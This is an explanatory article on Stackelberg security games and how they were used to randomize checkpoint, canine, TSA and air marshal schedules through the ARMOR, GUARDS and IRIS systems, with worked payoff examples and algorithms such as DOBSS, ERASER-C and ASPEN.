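# Stackelberg Security Games in Use: Airport, Air Marshal and Port Patrols, and What Their Models Leave Out in Networked Infrastructure

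## How a Stackelberg security game works

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has fewer guards than places to protect, and an attacker, who wants to do damage. The defender first settles on a plan for assigning the guards, and the attacker studies that plan before choosing where to strike. Game theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides a way to work out which plan leaves the defender best off. Since 2007, several American agencies, including the Los Angeles airport police, the Federal Air Marshal Service and the Coast Guard, have used such models to draw up schedules.

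Stackelberg games are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book, now in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010), gave economics its standard account of markets where one firm moves first and a rival responds. In 2006 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to compute the best randomized plan for whoever moves first. A group at the University of Southern California then used this idea in scheduling software that went into service at Los Angeles airport in August 2007, as Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*.

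### Targets, payoffs and coverage

A target is anything the attacker can strike and the defender can guard, such as an airport terminal, a flight or an electricity substation. The defender has a limited stock of resources (dog teams, checkpoints, marshals) to place on targets. For each target the modeller sets four payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good or bad an outcome is for a player. Each player has one payoff for an attack on the target when it is guarded and another for an attack when it is unguarded. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which an attack on a guarded target is worth 5 to the defender and −10 to the attacker, while an attack on the same target unguarded is worth −20 to the defender and 30 to the attacker.

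The defender's and attacker's payoffs need not be exact opposites. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker may still enjoy the publicity even if the police catch him. The formal definition in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) requires only that guarding a target make an attack there better for the defender and worse for the attacker.

A pure strategy is one definite choice, which is a target for the attacker and an assignment of guards to targets for the defender. A mixed strategy gives each pure strategy a probability, and a random draw decides which one is used that day. The defender's mixed strategy determines the coverage of each target, which is the probability that a guard is there when the attack comes. Suppose two guards protect three targets, and a coin toss sends them either to the first and second or to the second and third. The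 second target then has a coverage of one, and the other two have a coverage of one half.

In the standard model, payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard is there, so a plan can be scored from its list of coverages alone. Ten teams can cover a hundred targets in about 17 trillion ways, but the coverage list has only a hundred entries. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) built the faster algorithms in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* on a compact description of this sort.

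### The trouble with a fixed schedule

Suppose a single guard team must protect a terminal and a substation, and it guards the terminal from Monday to Friday and the substation at weekends. An attacker who watches for a fortnight will learn this schedule and attack the terminal on a Saturday. The weekday guarding therefore doesn't protect the terminal from an attacker who knows the schedule.

If the team instead chooses its post at random each morning, with a five-in-seven chance of choosing the terminal, it spends about as many days there over a year as before. The watcher can still learn the odds, but even after a year cannot tell where the team will be the next day. In *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues treat the police as the side that moves first because patrols are visible, and over time offenders can estimate how likely they are to meet one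 in a given place.

Randomizing schedules by hand is difficult because people who try it drift into patterns. Schedulers must also choose the odds of guarding each target. Equal odds put guards at places of little importance. Odds proportional to each target's value seem more sensible, but Jain and colleagues object that they don't account for an attacker who knows the odds and adjusts. The worked example below shows how large that error can be.

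### What open commitment gains

A defender can gain by letting the attacker learn the odds. Conitzer (2016) shows why with a small game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. One player picks Up or Down, the other picks Left or Right, and each cell of the table gives the first player's payoff followed by the second's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

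If both players choose at the same time, the first does better with Up whatever the second does. Knowing this, the second player chooses Left, and each gets 1. Suppose instead that the first player can commit to Down before the second moves. The second player's better reply is then Right, and the first player gets 2. She does better still by committing to a mixture that plays Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. Right is still slightly better than Left for the second player, so the first player's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the mixture approaches an even split, her payoff approaches 2.5.

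The gain depends on the promise being binding. If she merely announced Down, she would have reason to switch to Up, and he would expect it and play Left. He must also know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If he could see which action had been drawn before he moved, she would in effect have committed to a pure strategy picked at random, and could not do better than 2. A patrol can therefore let the odds become common knowledge as long as the next day's roster stays secret.

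Committing to a pure strategy, a single fixed move, can leave a player worse off. A rock, paper, scissors player who must declare her move in advance loses every time to an opponent who replies as well as he can, but he cannot exploit a declaration that she will play each move a third of the time. Against such an opponent, optimal commitment to a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to moves, never leaves the leader worse off than simultaneous play at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing only his or her own. The leader can always commit to the strategy from her best Nash equilibrium, and the follower's replies there remain best replies. If he breaks ties in her favour, she does at least as well as in that equilibrium, and she can often do better by committing to a different strategy. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel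 and Zamir, 2010) proved a version of this result that covers the leader's whole range of possible equilibrium payoffs.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, a defender who commits first to an optimal randomized strategy has the same expected payoff as one who moves at the same time as the attacker. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The defender therefore loses nothing by letting the attacker learn the patrol probabilities.

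### Strong Stackelberg equilibrium

The plan that the deployed systems look for is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium: the defender's best committed plan, given that the attacker responds optimally and breaks ties in the defender's favour. To put this in symbols, write c_t for the coverage of target t. The defender's expected payoff from an attack on t is

D(t) = c_t × D_guarded(t) + (1 − c_t) × D_unguarded(t)

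and the attacker's, A(t), has the same form with the attacker's two payoffs in place of the defender's. With the specimen payoffs of 5, −20, −10 and 30 and a coverage of 0.4, the defender expects 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−20) = −10 and the attacker expects 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 30 = 14. At a coverage of 0.75 the attacker's expectation falls to zero.

For any list of coverages c, the attack set contains the targets at which A(t) is highest. The attacker strikes t\*(c), the target in that set with the highest D(t). A strong Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a feasible c that maximizes D(t\*(c)) and the attacker's rule t\*. A list c is feasible if the available guards can produce its coverages. For example, if there is one team and it can be in only one place at a time, the coverages add up to at most 1.

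Because the attacker's choice of target changes with c, Conitzer describes a way to find the best c by considering one target at a time. The defender supposes that the attacker will strike a particular target. Among the plans that make this target at least as attractive to the attacker as any other, the defender finds the one with the smallest loss for the defender. This is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear, and computers solve those quickly. The defender repeats this for every target and keeps the best result.

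The defender needs an estimate of the attacker's payoffs for this calculation. The attacker needs to know only the coverages and his own payoffs, not the defender's. If the defender is unsure who the attacker is, the modeller can include several attacker types, each with its own payoffs and probability. Each type responds to the same plan according to its own payoffs, and the defender maximizes her average payoff across types, weighted by their probabilities.

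### A terminal and a substation

In the earlier example of a team with two places to guard, suppose the defender loses 10 if the attacker hits the terminal unguarded, 4 if he hits the substation unguarded, and nothing if he hits a guarded target. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum.

Let c be the coverage of the terminal. The team is at the substation the rest of the time, so the substation's coverage is 1 − c. If the attacker chooses the terminal, the team is absent with probability 1 − c, and the expected loss is 10(1 − c). If the attacker chooses the substation, the team is absent with probability c, and the expected loss is 4c.

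Suppose first that the attacker is to strike the terminal. He will do so only if 10(1 − c) is at least 4c, that is, if c is at most 5/7. Within that range the loss 10(1 − c) is smallest at c = 5/7, where it equals 20/7. Suppose next that he is to strike the substation. This requires c to be at least 5/7, and the loss 4c is again smallest at 5/7, and again equals 20/7. Both cases lead to the point at which the two attacks are equally attractive:

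10(1 − c) = 4c, so c = 10/14 = 5/7

The best plan covers the terminal with probability 5/7 and the substation with probability 2/7, and the expected loss is 20/7, or about 2.86. With any other division of the team's time, the attacker can cause a larger expected loss.

| Plan | Coverage of terminal | Attacker's best target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard the substation | 0 | Terminal | 10 |
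| Fair coin | 1/2 | Terminal | 5 |
| Three days in five at the terminal, at random | 3/5 | Terminal | 4 |
| Best plan | 5/7 | Either | 2.86 |
| Four days in five at the terminal, at random | 4/5 | Substation | 3.2 |
| Always guard the terminal | 1 | Substation | 4 |

The fair coin does worse than guarding the terminal every day, so randomizing with the wrong odds can be worse than not randomizing at all. The loss of 2.86 is an average over random draws of the roster, if an attack takes place. Any single attack causes a loss of 0, 4 or 10.

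With only these two targets, odds in proportion to value (10 to 4) happen to give the best plan. They no longer do if we add a car park where an unguarded attack would cause a loss of 1. Proportional odds would then send the team to the terminal two-thirds of the time, and the expected loss from an attack there would rise to 10/3, about 3.33. The best plan leaves the car park unguarded, because an attacker would gain only 1 there, against 2.86 at either of the other targets. Guarding it would take time away from the targets he might attack.

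### When the attacker's aims differ from the defender's losses

Under the best plan, the terminal and the substation are equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender loses 20/7 whichever one the attacker picks. In any zero-sum game, the attacker's choice between equally good targets doesn't affect the defender's loss. The tie-breaking rule starts to matter when the two sides value targets differently.

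Suppose the defender still loses 10 from a successful attack on the terminal and 4 from one on the substation, but the attacker wants headlines and gains 10 from either. With coverage c at the terminal, he is indifferent when 10(1 − c) = 10c, so at c = 1/2. The defender then expects to lose 4 × 1/2 = 2 if he chooses the substation and 5 if he chooses the terminal. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that he breaks the tie in her favor and chooses the substation. The justification is that she can make him prefer the substation by covering the terminal slightly more. At c = 0.51, attacking the substation is worth 5.1 to him and attacking the terminal 4.9, and her expected loss is 2.04. If he instead broke ties against her, she would have no best plan, because she could bring her expected loss as close to 2 as she liked but never reach it.

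If the players in the same variant moved simultaneously, the only Nash equilibrium would have the defender guarding each target half the time and the attacker striking the terminal with probability 2/7. Her expected loss would be 20/7, or about 2.86. Her guarding odds are the same in the Stackelberg plan, but committing first lowers her loss to about 2, because she can shift the odds very slightly, let the attacker learn of it, and so steer him to the target where she loses less. The odds agree because, as Korzhyk and colleagues proved, every strong Stackelberg plan in a security game is also a Nash equilibrium plan for the defender, provided that a guard who can cover some group of targets can also cover any part of it.

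Such ties are normal. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) considered leader-follower games with finitely many actions and payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution. They proved that, with probability one, the best commitment is unique and, if it is mixed, the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. In that case the leader does better to commit to a plan slightly to one side of the calculated optimum, as the defender does here with 0.51 instead of one half.

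## Canine patrols and checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport faced a larger version of the problem of the terminal and the substation. Some 60 to 70 million passengers a year used the airport, and several people had already been caught plotting to attack it. Its rings of defence were checkpoints on the roads in, patrols along those roads, bomb-sniffing dogs in the terminals, and passenger and baggage screening. The police didn't have enough officers to run every ring everywhere. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) point out in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that full coverage would also have delayed travellers.

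The police asked for a way to randomize. James Butts, who directed the force, explained in Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) that "one of the best things you can do is not be predictable." According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the researchers worked, the team presented its algorithm to officers in April 2007, then observed checkpoints in operation and revised the system based on police feedback. The resulting system, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), began scheduling checkpoints that August and canine patrols in November. The police kept it after a six-month trial ended in February 2008.

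### The old checkpoint schedule

Before ARMOR, officers rotated the checkpoints in a cycle with some random changes. Jain and colleagues examined those schedules and found that no checkpoint stayed on the same road for two days in a row.

Suppose there are five roads and one checkpoint, and each day the police choose at random among the four roads they didn't use the day before. Over a year, each road gets the checkpoint on about a fifth of the days, just as it would if they chose at random among all five. But anyone who passes the checkpoint on Tuesday knows that the same road will have no checkpoint on Wednesday.

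ARMOR makes a fresh draw each time, so a road that had the checkpoint on Tuesday can have it again on Wednesday.

### Two programs and many small games

ARMOR consists of two programs with the same architecture. The targets in the checkpoint program are the inbound roads, and the published tests used five. The targets in the canine program are the terminals. Most accounts list eight terminals, but the 2008 paper by Pita and colleagues lists seven.

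Each program builds a separate game for every time slot on every day, so the payoffs can change with traffic. A terminal may matter more in the morning than in the evening, for example. This also keeps the games small, since two dog teams working for two hours across seven terminals have 7⁴ = 2,401 possible timetables, but only 7² = 49 in any one hour. Checkpoints and dog patrols are also modeled separately, so neither plan accounts for what the other security measure might catch.

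To schedule dog patrols, an officer enters only the number of teams available on each day of the week and the number of days to schedule. For checkpoints, the officer enters only the number per time slot, the length of the slots and the number of days. The programs already contain the list of roads and terminals, because these rarely change. For security, the police run both programs on computers with no network connection.

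### Where the payoffs come from

The payoffs for each road depend on the chance that a checkpoint there would catch the attacker, the damage he could do if he came in that way, and how capable he is. Heavy traffic lowers the chance of a catch because officers on a busy road are more likely to miss a car. Since a checkpoint can miss the attacker, the payoff for a guarded road has to allow for misses. Suppose the police get a payoff of 5 for a catch and −20 for a successful attack, and the checkpoint catches the attacker 70% of the time. Their expected payoff on the guarded road is then 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−20) = −2.5.

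The terminals' payoffs depend on passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attack would bring, among other things. Security experts supplied confidential formulas that turn these conditions into payoffs. ARMOR stores the results for a wide range of conditions and uses the ones that fit the day, which spares officers slow, error-prone work. If the police receive a warning about one terminal, they can raise its payoff, and the next schedule will send more patrols there.

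The attacker's payoffs are also estimates, because nobody can ask him for them. Pita and colleagues therefore claimed in 2009 only that ARMOR makes the best use of a fixed number of teams if the payoffs are accurate.

### Several kinds of attacker

Airport police don't know in advance whether they will face terrorists, drug smugglers or petty criminals, so the model in ARMOR includes several attacker types. In the standard illustration, the police think there is a 20% chance of facing a hard-core, well-financed attacker and an 80% chance of facing an amateur, who could do much less harm. Each type may also decide not to attack.

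The real number of types is secret. The 2008 paper says the police considered four necessary, and the 2009 paper calls four the minimum.

A small example shows what the probabilities do. Suppose the police have one checkpoint for two roads, and that the checkpoint always works. A terrorist who gets through costs them 10 on the first road and 4 on the second. A smuggler who gets through costs them 1 on the first and 2 on the second. Each attacker gains what the police lose. Against the terrorist alone, the best coverage of the first road is 5/7, as it was for the terminal in the earlier example. Against the smuggler alone it is 1/3. With a 20–80 split, the two plans compare as follows:

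| Coverage of first road | Expected loss to terrorist | Expected loss to smuggler | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/7 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| 1/3 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 1.87 |

No other coverage beats 5/7. The police should guard the roads as if every attacker were the terrorist, although only one in five is. The best coverage stays at 5/7 until the probability that an attacker is the terrorist drops below one in six, and then it falls to 1/3.

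Pita and colleagues likewise found that, in a checkpoint game for the airport with two attacker types, the optimal checkpoint probabilities hardly changed while the probability of either type was between 0.1 and 0.9, and changed only at the extremes. This is useful because an estimate such as 20% can only be a rough guess. However, the test varied only the probabilities of the attacker types, so it doesn't show whether errors in the payoffs would matter.

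### From payoffs to coverage

Working through the targets one at a time, as in the earlier example, is quick with a single attacker type. It is much harder with several types, because each calculation has to assume a choice for every type at once. Four types with eight options each have 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations.

The first version of ARMOR used a method called DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver). It gives each attacker type one yes-or-no variable for each option, which makes 32 variables for four types with eight options. Exactly one variable per type must be "yes", and it must mark an option that gives that type at least as high a payoff as any other under the police's odds. DOBSS searches for the odds and yes-or-no choices that give the police the highest average payoff. On a week of real canine schedules, it solved games with four types within 80 seconds, while the older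 method could not solve games with more than two types in 20 minutes.

DOBSS returns a probability for each combination of posts, and the largest canine game had 784 combinations. The version that Jain and colleagues describe in 2010 instead returns the coverage of each target, using an algorithm that can also solve the far larger air marshal problem. This works at the airport because, as Ordóñez and colleagues note, ARMOR assumes that all dog teams are equally capable and that any team can go to any terminal. Any list of coverages that adds up to the number of teams is then feasible, as long as none exceeds one.

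### From coverage to a roster

The program has to draw an actual schedule because police can't carry out a probability. In an example from the 2008 paper, there are two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, and C matters much less than the others. The best plan might choose A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. A and B are then each covered 85% of the time and C 30%, which adds up to 200%, or two checkpoints.

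The program has to draw a whole combination of roads at once. If it decided each road separately with those odds, it would schedule all three checkpoints more than a fifth of the time, and the police have only two. The same odds can also produce very different schedules from week to week. In one airport shift, compared across two weeks, one location had no checkpoints in the first week and about 14% of them in the second.

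The schedule appears in a spreadsheet, a format the officers already knew. They can force a checkpoint at a given place and time (marked green), forbid one (red), or require at least one within a set of time slots (yellow). The designers thought it essential to let officers overrule the model, because they may have intelligence about a particular road that is not in the model.

If an officer overrules the program and forbids C in the example, all the probability shifts to A and B. Doing this once is harmless, but if he does it every day the roster becomes fixed, and an attacker who watches will learn to come in by C. The program warns officers when they force a combination that has little or no probability in the best plan, or forbid one that has a high probability, but it leaves the order in place. The designers had no solution for subtler conflicts between officers' orders and the planned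 probabilities. In practice the problem seems to have been small. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, in *Security Applications*, report that officers rarely used the feature, but that including it helped to win their confidence.

The officers objected to the first canine schedules, which specified the patrols in great detail. They preferred a looser schedule that let them respond to what they found. This gives up some control over where a team is at any moment, but the model represented only terminals and time slots, and a schedule that officers resent is unlikely to last.

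### GUARDS: many activities at many airports

ARMOR's designers could work with one police force to fit the system to two activities at one site. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency responsible for passenger screening, covered more than 400 airports, with about 48,000 security officers and hundreds of activities across its layers of security. The same research group built GUARDS (Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security) for the TSA.

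In GUARDS, a target is an area of an airport, such as the ticketing hall or the place where cargo waits. Each area has its own list of possible security activities, including perimeter patrols and the screening of cargo or employees, and officers can carry out several in the same area. A target therefore can't be described simply as guarded or unguarded. The attacker chooses both an area and a method of attack.

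In *GUARDS*, Pita, Tambe and colleagues describe each attack method by the security activities it evades, because listing every possible method for every airport would have been impractical. An attacker can plan to evade one or more activities in an area, and each evasion lowers his payoff. A simpler model, with one attack per area and a lower chance of success for each activity the TSA adds, would lead the agency to pick the most effective activities first every time, and an attacker could plan around them.

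The paper's small example has two areas with two interchangeable activities each, and enough staff to run two activities in total. Each cell gives the TSA's payoff, then the attacker's.

| Activities run | Attack area 1 directly | Attack area 1, evading one activity | Attack area 2 directly | Attack area 2, evading one activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in area 1 | 2, −1 | 4, −3 | −20, 10 | −17, 7 |
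| One in each | 2, −1 | −2, 0 | 5, −5 | −4.5, −0.5 |
| Both in area 2 | −10, 5 | −8, 3 | 5, −5 | 8, −8 |

Some entries are averages. When one activity runs in each area, an attacker who prepares to evade one activity in area 1 guesses right half the time, which gives the TSA −8, and wrong half the time, which gives it 4. The average is −2. (The paper prints the attacker's payoff in the last cell of the middle row as −5, but the average of 7 and −8 is −0.5.)

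If the TSA never changes which activity it runs in each area, an attacker who has noticed this will attack area 2 and evade the activity there, which gives the TSA a payoff of −17. If it still runs one activity in each area but tosses a coin to decide which activity goes where, the attacker's best option is to attack area 1 with one evasion, and the TSA's payoff rises to −2. The best plan also varies how many activities each area gets. It puts both in area 1 with probability 4/21, one in each area with probability 14/21 and both in area 2 with probability 3/21. The TSA's expected payoff is then 2/7, or about 0.29, if the attacker breaks ties in its favour.

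Grouping interchangeable activities also shrinks the game. Here it reduces the TSA's options from six to three, but a real airport can have 10¹³ or more combinations of activities. In tests with three activities per area, the ungrouped game took 177 seconds to solve for four areas and ran out of memory with more. The grouped game took about a second for ten areas.

Collecting the inputs was harder. The TSA's headquarters wanted a common standard but couldn't write one plan to suit every airport, so it defined the areas, the activities and what staff could do. Each airport then answered set questions about its own areas, such as how many people an attack might kill and whether access was restricted, and a formula turned the answers into payoffs. The researchers found that without such questions, an agency may rate a successful attack as −10 for itself and 10 for the attacker in every area,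 which leaves no basis for protecting one area more than another. An early version also lost some users' trust because it cut off the decimals in its percentages, and those who saw totals below 100% concluded that it was leaving staff idle.

An initial version of GUARDS was being tested at the Pittsburgh and Los Angeles airports in December 2009. *GUARDS and PROTECT* (An, Pita and colleagues, 2011) reports that by March 2011 the TSA had received the system, was testing it at an unnamed airport, and intended to use it nationwide if the tests succeeded. The later chapter by Ordóñez and colleagues still describes it as under evaluation at one undisclosed airport.

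## Scheduling air marshals on flights

The Federal Air Marshal Service puts undercover officers on American commercial flights. Scheduling them is like scheduling the dog teams in Los Angeles, but the problem is far larger and the marshals have to travel with what they protect. When Kiekintveld and colleagues described the task in 2009, US airlines flew about 27,000 domestic and over 2,000 international flights a day, many more than the service could staff. They argue that the possibility of a marshal on board deters attackers, but less so if someone can predict which flights will have none.

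The University of Southern California group built a scheduling program for the service called IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling). After an internal evaluation, the service put it into limited use on international flights in October 2009. Tsai, Rathi and colleagues write in *IRIS* that the group could not simply reuse ARMOR because there were too many possible assignments, there were too many payoffs to type in, and the assignments had to follow the rules on which flights one person can take in succession.

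### One number per flight

There are about 10⁴¹ ways to place 20 marshals on 1,000 flights (Tambe, 2022, *Game Theory and Security*). A computer checking a billion of them per second would need more than 10²⁴ years to check them all. DOBSS, the method used in the first version of ARMOR, needs a list of every possible assignment, so it could not be used here.

IRIS instead started from the list of coverages, which has only 1,000 entries in this case. An algorithm called ERASER first used this shortcut, and a version called ERASER-C also handles travel rules. Jain and colleagues report that in a test with 15 targets and five guards, ERASER-C took 0.044 seconds and DOBSS took 11.74.

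The shortcut works only if the payoffs from an attack on one flight don't depend on which other flights have marshals. Suppose there are two marshals and four flights. Under one plan, a coin toss sends the marshals to either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4. Under another, it sends them to either flights 1 and 3 or flights 2 and 4. Both plans give every flight a coverage of one half. If the defender loses 10 when flight 1 is attacked without a marshal and nothing when it is attacked with one, the expected loss from an attack on flight 1 is 5 under both plans.

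Now suppose that flights 1 and 2 leave from neighbouring gates, and that a marshal waiting for flight 2 may spot an attacker boarding flight 1, which lowers the expected loss on an unguarded flight 1 from 10 to 6. Under the first plan, flight 2 never has a marshal when flight 1 has none, so the expected loss is still 5. Under the second plan, flight 2 always has a marshal when flight 1 has none, so the expected loss falls to 3. The second plan is better, but a program that uses only coverages would rate the two equally because their coverages are identical. IRIS assumes that such effects don't exist, and a later section discusses the consequences of this assumption when targets are connected.

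### From 10,284 inputs to 114

Each flight still needs its four payoffs. In a test on a week of real data with 2,571 flights, that came to 10,284 numbers. Officers would have had to enter them again whenever the flights changed.

IRIS calculates the payoffs from ratings of the attributes that make a flight risky, using a formula the service keeps secret. Tsai and colleagues mention passenger numbers, the flight path and the cities at each end as relevant data, and Jain, An and Tambe, in *Security Games Applied to Real-World*, add special events that temporarily raise the risk. The approach follows a standard way of estimating terrorism risk from the threat, the target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack. Existing databases can fill in each flight's attributes automatically.

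In the same test, officers had to enter only 114 values, about a ninetieth as many. The number stays the same if the airlines add flights, because a destination's rating applies to every flight that goes there. But a mistake in one rating also affects all of those flights. Officers can change the payoffs of a single flight if they have intelligence about it, but they rarely need to.

### Tours that bring marshals home

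Unlike airport dog teams, which can go to any terminal, air marshals can only board flights that leave from their current city. They also need time to board and disembark. IRIS therefore assigns marshals to tours, which are sequences of flights that one person can legally fly and that return to the starting city. The Federal Air Marshal Service supplies the list of legal tours and the number of marshals at each office.

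Tours limit which coverages are possible. In an example from Jain and colleagues, one marshal can fly either a tour of flights 1 and 2 or a tour of flights 2 and 3. Coverages of one half for flight 1, zero for flight 2 and one half for flight 3 add up to 1, so a dog team could provide them. The marshal cannot, because both tours include flight 2.

ERASER-C handles this by choosing a probability for each tour. The coverage of a flight is the sum of the probabilities of the tours that include it, and it cannot exceed 1. The probabilities of the tours flown from one office cannot add up to more than the number of marshals there. To these limits the program adds two conditions for every flight t:

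0 ≤ k − A(t) ≤ (1 − a_t) × Z

d − D(t) ≤ (1 − a_t) × Z

As before, A(t) and D(t) are the attacker's and defender's expected payoffs from an attack on t. The variable a_t is 1 for the flight the attacker chooses and 0 for all others, and Z is a large constant. For the chosen flight, the right-hand sides are zero, so k equals the attacker's payoff there. Since k must be at least A(t) for every flight, no other flight gives the attacker a higher payoff. The defender's payoff d cannot exceed D(t) for the chosen flight, and the program maximizes d. For the other flights, Z is large enough that the upper limits have no effect.

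In a test with 2,571 flights, 2,416 tours and up to 500 marshals, ERASER-C finished in under 15 minutes. The flights were real, but the researchers made up the payoffs and the numbers of marshals.

### Coverages that no roster can deliver

ERASER-C checks the limits on each flight and each office, but it doesn't check whether the tours fit together on any one day. *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* (Jain, Kardeş and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which they don't. It has five flights and three marshals, each flight may have at most one marshal, and the legal tours are the flight pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–1.

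If each tour has a probability of one half, the plan uses 2.5 marshals on average, which is within the limit of three. Each flight belongs to two tours, so its coverage is 1. Under ERASER-C, all five flights can therefore always have a marshal.

On any given day, two marshals can fly tours that don't overlap, such as 1–2 and 3–4. Every remaining tour includes a flight that already has a marshal, so the third marshal stays at home and one flight goes unguarded. The service does best by varying which flight that is, which gives each flight a coverage of 0.8. The defender's payoff is 1 for an attack on a guarded flight and −5 for an attack on an unguarded one. ERASER-C computes a payoff of 1, but the best achievable is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2.

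This example depends on the rule against two marshals on one flight. Without that rule, tours 1–2, 3–4 and 4–5 together would cover every flight. The problem did not affect the first version of IRIS as long as its tours were one flight out and one flight back, the case ERASER-C was designed for. Longer tours through several cities are common on domestic routes, and ERASER-C's answers for them can be wrong.

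### Generating combinations as they are needed

A program that works with whole combinations of tours, one tour for each working marshal, avoids this mistake because it lists only combinations that the service could fly. The difficulty is the length of the list, which can reach around 10⁴³ combinations with 100 flights, three flights per tour and ten marshals.

The best plan needs very few of the possible combinations. Carathéodory's theorem implies that mixing at most 1,001 combinations can produce any achievable list of coverages for 1,000 flights, so all others can have a probability of zero. The 2010 paper's algorithm, ASPEN, looks for the useful combinations without listing the rest. It uses branch and price, a large-scale optimization technique that divides a problem into cases (branching) and finds the next option worth adding (pricing).

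The five flights can illustrate how pricing works. This example assumes the attacker is to strike flight 5 and starts with a single combination, tours 1–2 and 3–4.

1. A first program, called the master problem, finds the best plan using only the combinations collected so far. At the start, flight 5 is never guarded and the defender's payoff is −5.
2. The solution also gives each flight a weight, which measures how much extra coverage there would help. At first all the weight is on flight 5.
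3. A second program, the subproblem, searches all legal combinations for the one whose flights have the highest total weight. Here it finds one that includes flight 5, such as 2–3 with 4–5, which leaves out flight 1.
4. The master problem adds the new combination and solves again. The best plan now tosses a coin between the two combinations, flights 1 and 5 each have a coverage of one half, and the payoff rises to −2.

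In the next round, flights 1 and 5 each have a weight of one half. A combination that includes both scores 1, while the current plan scores only 0.5 on average, so adding the combination will help. The payoff improves with each round:

| Flights left out by the combinations so far | Probability of each combination | Lowest coverage | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| 5, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −2 |
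| 5, 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | −0.5 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 | −0.2 |

After the last round, every flight has a weight of one fifth. No combination includes more than four flights, so none can score above 0.8, the current plan's score. The program can therefore stop, because no combination, including those it has not examined, would improve the plan.

The subproblem must find the best combination without trying them all. ASPEN treats marshals as units flowing through a network from their offices to a common end point. Each legal tour is a path, and each flight on the path is a link with room for one marshal and a number determined by the flight's weight. An extra path is for the marshals who stay at home. The flow with the lowest total corresponds to the best combination. Because a flight can belong to many tours, one more rule limits the total flow over all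 the links that stand for the same flight. Without that rule, this would be an ordinary flow problem, which computers solve quickly.

These steps cover only one choice of target by the attacker, and a real problem has thousands. In its branching step, ASPEN first solves a much easier game that ignores most of the limits that tours impose. This rules out some flights and gives an optimistic payoff for the defender for each flight the attacker might choose. ASPEN then solves the real problem one flight at a time, starting with the flight that has the highest optimistic payoff. If the real payoff for that flight is −3 and the next flight's optimistic payoff is −3.5, the search ends because no remaining flight can give the defender a better result.

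Tests with 200 flights, 1,000 tours and ten marshals had as many as 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. ASPEN generated 510 of them on average when each tour had three flights and 941 when each had five. On a problem with 600 out-and-back tours, ASPEN generated 126 combinations, while a version without the optimistic payoffs generated 1,532 within a 30-minute limit. ASPEN was also up to six times as fast as ERASER-C on out-and-back tours, although ERASER-C's times included the extra step of turning its coverages into combinations that marshals could fly.

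Tambe, Jain and colleagues report in *Game Theory for Security* that IRIS was using ASPEN by 2012. Later work on the technique includes *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game* (2024), which shortens the computation by adding constraints that rule out useless parts of the search without excluding any valid solution.

### Which cases are easy

ASPEN is fast on the problems its designers tried, but no known method is fast on all such problems. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) separates the easy cases from the hard ones. The easy cases can be solved in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The others are NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for them would also yield one for a large class of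 other difficult problems. Few researchers expect that such a method exists.

| | One flight per tour | Pairs of one outbound and one return flight | Any tours of up to two flights | Tours of three or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any marshal can fly any tour** | Easy | Easy | Easy | NP-hard |
| **Marshals differ in the tours they can fly** | Easy | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The hard cases stay hard even in zero-sum games, and the proof for tours of three flights uses a known problem. Given a set of items and a collection of groups of three, it is NP-hard to decide whether some of the groups cover every item exactly once. If each item becomes a flight, each group becomes a tour, and there are a third as many marshals as flights, the defender can guard every flight all the time only if such a cover exists. A method that always found the best patrol plan quickly would therefore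 solve the covering problem quickly too.

When each marshal guards a single flight, a theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann guarantees that a random roster can achieve any coverage probabilities that respect the limits on each marshal and each flight, even if the marshals differ. That guarantee can fail when marshals fly pairs of flights. Suppose A and B are outbound flights, and X and Y are return flights. One marshal can fly A–X or B–Y, and the other can fly A–Y or B–X. If each marshal chooses between the two available tours with equal probability, the coverage probabilities for each flight add up to 1. Yet one of the four flights is always unguarded, because the two marshals' tours always share exactly one flight.

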